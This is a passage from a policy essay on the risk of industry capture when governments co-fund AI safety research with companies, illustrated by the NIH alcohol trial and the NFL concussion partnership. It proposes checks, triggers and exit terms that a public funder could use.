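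His figures don't completely rule out that the clause discouraged agreements, though. The number of standard agreements roughly doubled every year from 1986 to 1989, then stopped growing just as the clause came in. It averaged about 40 a year from 1996 to 2000, a quarter more than under the clause. But the NIH's budget grew by half between the two periods, so the number of agreements per dollar fell. Biotechnology shares also lost half their value between the end of 1992 and the end of 1994, which could explain some of the weakness before repeal.

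The number of agreements also doesn't measure their value. If one large drug company had left and two small ones had signed, the count would have gone up while the amount of research might have fallen. Varmus may have known of such cases, since his staff reviewed the collaborations themselves, but the yearly totals aren't enough to confirm it.

The clause was a poor test of price limits in any case, because it never told a company what price it could charge. That left companies unsure what the clause would cost them and guaranteed patients no benefit. A fixed rule, such as a promise to charge public hospitals no more than the lowest price in any comparable country, would have been easier for both sides to value. According to the NIH (1994), a review panel also asked whether it made sense to negotiate licence terms before anyone knew what the research would produce. A funder can deal with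 this by setting a formula at the start and letting the amount depend on the result.

Companies accept price terms when they want the deal enough. Love mentions several contracts that included such terms under Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine and treatment programme. A small AI start-up that needs a grant might also agree to them, but a frontier developer has little reason to, because the entire Alignment Project would be a minor expense for it.

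### Sharing returns among countries

When several governments pay for a programme, they also have to divide the returns. Juijn and colleagues suggest a shareholder system for CFG's laboratory, which would help smaller countries while encouraging larger ones to invest more. The laboratory could spend its income on more research or use it to lower taxpayers' bills.

Those two aims conflict. Suppose 20 countries share a surplus of €100 million. The largest contributor paid 20% of the budget and the smallest paid 0.5%. If they divide the money by contribution, the largest gets €20 million and the smallest €500,000. If they divide half of it equally and the rest by contribution, the largest gets €12.5 million and the smallest €2.75 million. The second rule gives small countries more, but the largest contributor gets €7.5 million less and needs another reason to pay so much. The proposal does not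 specify a formula.

There may be no surplus to divide for a long time. If half of the €25 billion planned for data centres went on chips that last four years, the laboratory would have to set aside about €3 billion a year to replace them. Member countries would then get most of their return in kind, as computing time, trained researchers and early use of the models. They should agree on how to share these benefits too, since a country with many AI companies could use far more computing time than one with few.

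Juijn and colleagues say that if EU countries borrowed together to fund the laboratory, as CFG proposes, it would have to be designed to pay for itself. That would give the board that Petropoulos and colleagues propose another financial reason to keep a model closed. The laboratory's founding rules should therefore specify who can distribute a surplus and by what formula, and allow distribution only after the board has made its release decisions on non-financial grounds.

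CFG's summary also mentions sharing benefits with participating businesses. A company that held shares alongside the governments would gain whenever the laboratory kept a model closed and charged for it. A safer arrangement would give companies access as customers and leave any surplus to the public members.

### When the government shares the company's interests

A government that shares a company's profits has a reason to want that company to succeed. This is a serious problem if the government also decides whether the company's products are safe enough to sell, though it can be harmless otherwise.

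American politicians and companies have proposed such stakes in AI developers. Sam Altman of OpenAI outlined a plan for a public wealth fund in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). In June Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on AI companies, payable in shares. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that in July OpenAI was discussing giving the government 5% of the company and wanted other laboratories to do something similar. A source told Reuters that month that Anthropic had not discussed a government stake with the administration. Asked more recently about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, President Trump told TIME "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

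At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI is seeking, a 5% stake would be worth $70 billion. If officials delayed a dangerous model and the company lost 2% of its value, the government's stake would lose $1.4 billion, nearly 40 times the Alignment Project's entire fund. Axios pointed out that a stake would give the government a financial interest in whether to limit a release. Washington had already delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 days before the offer, according to Tom's Hardware.

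Making the stake passive, as with Intel, stops officials from running the company but doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because they keep their power as regulators. The government can still raise the value of its own shares by approving the company's product.

A share of sales creates the same conflict. In 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from AI chip sales in China as a condition of export permission, according to Fortune (2025). The government would collect $1.5 billion on $10 billion of sales, and would lose that money if it blocked the exports on national security grounds.

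Public ownership can also make people doubt a fair decision. If a government institute passed a model made by a company the state partly owned, readers would discount the result for the same reason they would discount a test the developer had paid for. Quartz suggests that allies could also start asking whether American AI companies are independent of Washington, and compares this to American suspicion of Huawei, the Chinese network equipment maker.

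Critics on the right object for other reasons. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, called Sanders's proposal a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

A public stake in a single developer gives officials more reason to protect that company than taxing its profits does. Supporters of public stakes can fairly reply that governments already share in company profits through tax, and that a 25% tax rate gives them five times as large an interest as a 5% stake. But the tax applies to all companies, so if customers leave one developer for a domestic rival, the treasury collects much the same amount. A fund with equal stakes in every developer would weaken the incentive to protect any one of them, though it would still lose money from any rule that cost the whole industry.

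How long the government holds the shares also matters. Hill and Menke estimate in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* that Altman's plan would raise about $800 billion if six large companies each gave 5%. They calculate that selling a tenth of the shares each year would yield about $1.4 trillion over a decade if prices rose by 10% a year. They consider that too little and prefer a permanent fund like Norway's. A permanent fund would probably earn more, but it would also make the conflict permanent. Selling the shares on a published timetable would eventually end the conflict.

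The same risk exists on a much smaller scale inside a research programme. Suppose a public institute gets £5 million of its £25 million annual budget from royalties on one company's monitoring tool. A study showing that the tool doesn't work would cost the institute a fifth of its income. The funder should map its own financial interests as it does a co-funder's, and publish them. It should also send royalties and the proceeds of share sales to the general budget, or to a separate fund whose managers have no contact with the people who test models, so that nobody's research depends on the company's success.

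## Checking for capture during the programme, and ending a partnership

The public funder needs a way to notice if a co-funded programme starts to drift towards a company's interests. The funder should collect the same few figures every year, starting before the first company joins, so that it can tell whether a company's arrival changed anything.

### What to measure

| What may be captured | What to count each year | An innocent reason for a bad figure |
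|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Grants and applications on each topic, against the published priorities | Few good teams work on the topic |
| Findings | Favourable results in projects with and without company support | The company backed a more accurate method |
| Results | Licences requested, granted and refused, and the time each took, by type of user | Some users asked for more complicated terms |
| Independence | Share of projects that would stop if one company left | Nobody else sells what the projects need |

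Counts of grants by topic can be unreliable, since an official who doesn't want to report a shortage can relabel a few grants. Strauss and colleagues classified AI papers with o3-mini, a model made by OpenAI, one of the companies whose research they were comparing. Nothing suggests that this skewed their counts, but a funder that classifies grants this way can avoid the concern by using a model from a company outside the programme. Two people who don't know which projects have company support should then check a sample by hand.

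Comparing findings by funding source can show little difference even in a field with a lot of industry money. McCambridge and Hartwell (2014), in *Has industry funding biased studies of the protective effects of alcohol*, looked at long-term studies of drinking and heart disease. They found no sign of a funding effect on four of their six outcomes, including deaths from all causes. The other two outcomes concerned strokes. Studies with possible industry funding linked alcohol to a 12% lower risk of having a stroke, while the others found a 7% higher risk, which was too small to distinguish from no effect.

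*The emperor has no clothes* describes an analysis of systematic reviews on the same subject, which found a much stronger pattern. Every review with industry funding connections reported benefits from low-dose drinking, while the wider literature was mixed. Both results can be right, because whoever writes a review chooses which studies to include and how to weigh them. A programme should therefore compare both its individual studies and its evidence summaries by funding source. It can also compare each draft that a company saw with the published version, which will often reveal more than a handful of results would.

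The funder should compare how different users' licence requests are handled. If co-funders received all 10 licences they asked for within a month, while rival developers received 4 of 12 after an average of five months, someone should explain the gap. Nobody has to request an open licence, so where results are openly licensed, the funder should instead list the results that researchers haven't released, with the reasons.

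A company's share of the budget can badly understate how much the programme depends on it. Suppose a company supplies 10% of the money, but 24 of the 60 projects run on its machines or study its models. If the company left, nine of those projects could move elsewhere within three months, but the other 15, a quarter of the programme, would stop. The funder can measure this dependence by asking every team what it would do if the company left tomorrow, and by checking a few answers with a trial move.

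The funder should also count staff moves between the programme and its co-funders, in both directions. The number alone means little in a small field. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, advertises that its technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and their experience is probably a large part of why it can test advanced models at all. The decisions people made before they moved are more informative. If four officials leave for co-funders within two years, the funder should check which grants, licences and disputes involving those companies each official handled in their last year.

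Researchers move too, and tracking them takes little effort. Bosten and Kleinberg used software to sort more than 99% of authors' affiliations by looking for brand names and abbreviations such as "GmbH". A funder could search its grantees' papers the same way, though it would miss any tie an author doesn't list.

### Testing whether a topic is missing

Suppose a programme's published plan says that 30% of its work should concern harms from AI systems already in use, but doesn't reserve any money for that work. The programme makes 60 grants, so about 18 should be on this topic, but only nine are.

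To see whether bad luck could explain this, we can assume that each grant has an independent 30% chance of being on the topic. The probability of exactly *k* on-topic grants is C(60, *k*) × 0.3^*k* × 0.7^(60−*k*), where C(60, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* grants out of 60. This gives 0.37% for nine grants, 0.15% for eight and about 0.07% for seven or fewer. In total, a count of nine or lower would occur about 0.6% of the time, or once in 170 rounds.

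Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the shortage, but the test doesn't show who or what caused it. Perhaps few people applied. The funder can check this by comparing the grants with the applications, as in these two versions of a round with 400 applicants.

| | Applications on the topic | Success rate on the topic | Success rate for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few applied | 60 of 400 | 9 of 60 (15%) | 51 of 340 (15%) |
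| Many applied | 120 of 400 | 9 of 120 (7.5%) | 51 of 280 (18%) |

If few applied, the panel treated the topic like any other, and the shortage arose before review began. The field may be small, or its researchers may lack data. But the call may also have put them off, or they may have been afraid to annoy a co-funder. To tell these explanations apart, the funder can check how many people applied on the topic before the company joined, and ask researchers who work on it why they didn't apply.

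If many applied, the topic lost out during selection. The proposals may have been weaker, so this doesn't prove bias. To check, the funder could take 20 rejected proposals on the topic and 20 funded ones on other topics, remove the names, and ask reviewers without company ties to score them all. If these reviewers also prefer the funded proposals, the topic needs better applicants. If they don't, the problem lies with the panel, though its members may just share a taste for a certain kind of research. Only records of who spoke to whom and who took part in each decision could connect the result to a company.

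A funder that tests many topics will also get false alarms. With ten topics and a 1% threshold, about one round in ten could produce a false alarm. The funder should therefore choose the topics and the threshold before the round opens, and treat a low count as a reason to look at the applications.

### The alcohol trial

In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) shut down a $100 million trial testing whether moderate drinking protects the heart. The trial was a project of its National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism. Five drinks companies (Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard) had agreed to pay about two-thirds of the cost through a private foundation that supports the NIH.

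The researchers and officials sought this money themselves. *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge, 2020) analysed emails that the NIH later released and found that two researchers first approached Diageo in 2013. The next year, two scientists and a senior federal health official pitched the trial at a luxury hotel in Palm Beach, according to the New York Times' *A Study Examines Alcohol’s Benefits. The Industry Is Funding It*. The scientists told alcohol executives that it was "a unique opportunity to show that moderate alcohol consumption is safe" (Begley and Joseph, 2018, *Controversial NIH study of 'moderate drinking' will be terminated after scathing report*).

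The companies and their trade bodies then discussed 14 aspects of the trial with the people planning it. They asked whether breast cancer would be one of the outcomes, whether the trial would exclude women with a family history of it, and how the researchers would communicate negative results. One executive suggested a narrower age range. The institute had not yet received any money from the companies, but it already depended on them. Its officials could not easily object, because they accepted that the trial was very unlikely to go ahead without industry money.

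Journalists exposed the arrangement through freedom-of-information requests and interviews with former officials. After a report in March 2018, the NIH's director asked a working group to investigate. The group found that staff at the alcohol institute had sought the money inappropriately, hidden key facts from colleagues and steered the funding to a researcher of their choice. It also found serious faults in the trial's design. There were too few patients and too short a follow-up to show much about cancer, and the main outcome left out heart failure, so the trial "could show benefits while missing harms".

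When the NIH suspended the trial in May, it had enrolled 105 of the nearly 8,000 people it needed, a target given by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. An advisory council then voted unanimously to stop the trial, according to Scientific American's *Controversial Alcohol Study Cancelled by U.S. Health Agency*, and the NIH announced the closure on 15 June. Healio (2018) lists Anheuser-Busch InBev, the largest brewer, as a funder only until 9 June, six days before the announcement. Outsourcing-Pharma's *NIH halts trial funding following ‘significant process irregularities’* (2018) reports that the institute had promised $20 million and private donors $67.7 million. The trial had spent $15.8 million of this.

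Stopping early saved most of the money but left unresolved whether moderate drinking protects the heart. The researchers stand by the scientific integrity of their decisions, and the hospital that led the trial defended its lead scientist's record. There are no trial results to show whether the design would have misled anyone. The evidence of capture comes from the emails and the design, and a comparison of findings by funding source would have come years too late.

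A log of meetings between officials and companies could have exposed the problem in 2013, if an honest official had kept it. Since the staff hid what they were doing, the funder would also have needed someone outside the institute to check the log against travel records and emails. The working group concluded that early contact with officials gave the chosen scientist an advantage no other applicant had. Competing applicants might also have noticed this if the institute had published the date those talks began.

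The working group also came close to running a topic test. It noticed that the institute had cut funding for some research relevant to alcohol policy, but concluded that research portfolios often change over time. Portfolios also change at captured institutes, so this did not rule out capture. Mitchell and colleagues thought the conclusion needed further investigation. One email appeared to show an institute director assuring an industry executive that the institute would not fund more work on alcohol marketing by a particular group of researchers. Comparing applications with grants in that area would have been a sensible next step.

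Contact between the institute and the industry went well beyond the trial. Mitchell and McCambridge (2023), in *Interactions Between the U.S. National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism*, obtained 4,784 pages of emails and identified 43 staff who dealt with 15 companies and industry bodies between 2013 and 2020. Contact with the spirits makers' trade association went through a former senior employee of the institute. In one exchange about choosing the institute's next director, the writer invited the recipient to raise any real objections to the candidates.

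The request covered only industry addresses, so these emails can't show whether the institute was less open with health charities or other researchers. A public funder's log should record contacts with everyone who has an interest in the research, because a long list of company meetings alone might only mean that officials talk to a lot of people.

### The football league and the NIH

The National Football League (NFL), which runs professional American football, promised $30 million for research through the same NIH foundation. In 2015 it backed out, in a bitter dispute, of a major study awarded to a researcher who had criticised the league, according to ESPN reporting summarised in WGBH's *NFL, NIH End Partnership for Concussion Research With $16M Unspent* (2017). The NIH let the agreement expire in August 2017 and said it was funding concussion research directly.

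The NIH kept control of its award, so the league didn't choose who did the research. But the league could decide whether to fund each study. The NIH paid the full cost of research that the league didn't want to support, while more than half of the promised $30 million remained unspent.

The NFL then chose where the rest went. It announced that it would give $7.65 million to a Defense Department programme on concussion in athletes and military cadets, and the same amount to an NIH-funded study of brain injuries at 18 sites. The National Institute on Aging received $2.25 million, including $1 million of new money, to spend as it wished. A co-funder that had fallen out with a public agency was thus able to take back its unspent money and choose other public research to support. The projects may well be good, and the league says it consulted experts.

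### Changes to AI partnerships

There seems to be no public case yet of a government ending an AI research partnership because a company had gained too much influence. The Alignment Project is unlikely to run again in 2026, and its website doesn't explain why. Nothing suggests capture, but a few sentences of explanation would let outsiders rule out a dispute with a backer.

The closest example is the new ownership terms Epoch AI adopted after the FrontierMath controversy, but no public funder was involved. As with the alcohol trial, the change came after outsiders drew attention to the deal.

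### Terms for ending a partnership

Every partnership should lapse on a set date unless the funder renews it. The NIH could let its agreement with the NFL expire, but it needed a three-month investigation to close the alcohol trial. For AI, a two-year term with a check after the first year seems reasonable, because a company's products and interests can change a lot in that time. However, companies may not build special access for a partner that could soon leave, and researchers need grants of three or four years. The funder can reduce these problems by letting studies continue after the partnership ends.

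Some events shouldn't wait for the next review. The contract can name them and say what each one starts.

| Trigger | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| A co-funder asks to change a finding or block a grant | The funder records the request, and an independent board reviews it within 30 days |
| An official discusses an open call privately with a co-funder | The official leaves the selection process and the funder pauses the call |
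| More than 20% of projects would stop if one company left | No new projects may rely on that company until the share falls |
| A topic receives less than half of its planned grants | Outside reviewers compare the grants with the applications |
| A company withholds promised money or access | The board decides within 30 days whether to end the partnership |

The 20% limit is a judgement, and a programme that studies closed models may need a higher one. None of these events ends the partnership automatically, since a topic can fall short for innocent reasons and a payment can be late by accident. But if officials alone decide how to respond, they may never act, as with America's unused march-in rights. An automatic review, followed by a decision from people who didn't negotiate the deal, avoids both problems.

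The contract should also say that the company can't reclaim committed money, meaning money the funder has already awarded to researchers or promised to an open call. If a company has paid £10 million, of which £6 million is in running grants and £1 million is in an open call, it can't reclaim that £7 million whatever happens. What should happen to the remaining £3 million depends on who was at fault. If the company broke the agreement, the money should stay in the programme. If officials were at fault, as in the alcohol trial, the money should go back to the company, because keeping it would reward the public funder for its own misconduct.

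The company may then offer the refund to another public body, as the NFL did. That body should screen the offer as if it were new and ask why the previous partnership ended.

Studies already under way need continued access to the company's models and machines, whichever side ends the partnership. This protects researchers and makes it easier for the funder to end the partnership, because officials will put up with a lot of interference to avoid wrecking 15 projects. The contract could guarantee access until each study ends, for up to 18 months. A company can still break that promise, so the programme still needs its reserve and its plans for moving work elsewhere.

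The funder should publish its reasons within a month of ending a partnership. The statement should give the dates, the trigger, the evidence, and what will happen to the money and the running studies, and it should include the company's reply. It should stick to what people did, since motives are hard to prove and a company may sue over a wrong guess. The funder should also publish a statement when a partnership ends on good terms, or people will start to take silence as a sign of trouble.

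The NIH's handling of the alcohol trial is a fairly good model. It published the working group's report with the emails, which let Mitchell and colleagues work out which companies had asked for what. But it declined to say what it did about the staff involved, and by 2020 it had not published a second internal review.

### What a small programme can afford

The yearly checks for a programme with 60 grants might take 40 days of work. At £600 a day, they would cost £24,000, which is less than 0.1% of a budget the size of the Alignment Project's. The same checks would be harder to justify in a programme with £2 million and 12 grants, and some of them wouldn't work there.

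The topic test is the clearest example. With 12 grants and a 30% target, a round with no grants on the topic would happen by chance 1.4% of the time, so no result could pass a 1% threshold. With 20 grants, six would be expected on the topic, but three or fewer would occur by chance in 11% of rounds. The funder could combine three rounds of 20 to get its 60 grants, but then it might take three years to notice a problem.

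A small programme should drop the statistics and keep the records that would have mattered in the alcohol trial. Officials can log their contacts with companies in a few minutes a week and publish the log every quarter. Once a year, someone outside the programme should ask grantees whether anyone has pressed them to change their work and what they would do if a co-funder left. With only 12 grantees, a company could easily guess who had complained, so several small programmes should share one survey and publish the combined answers.

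This reduced version might take ten days a year and cost £6,000. That cost is easy to accept if a company offers £100,000 a year. If it offers £10,000, more than half of the money would go on monitoring the company, and the programme would do better to refuse the offer.
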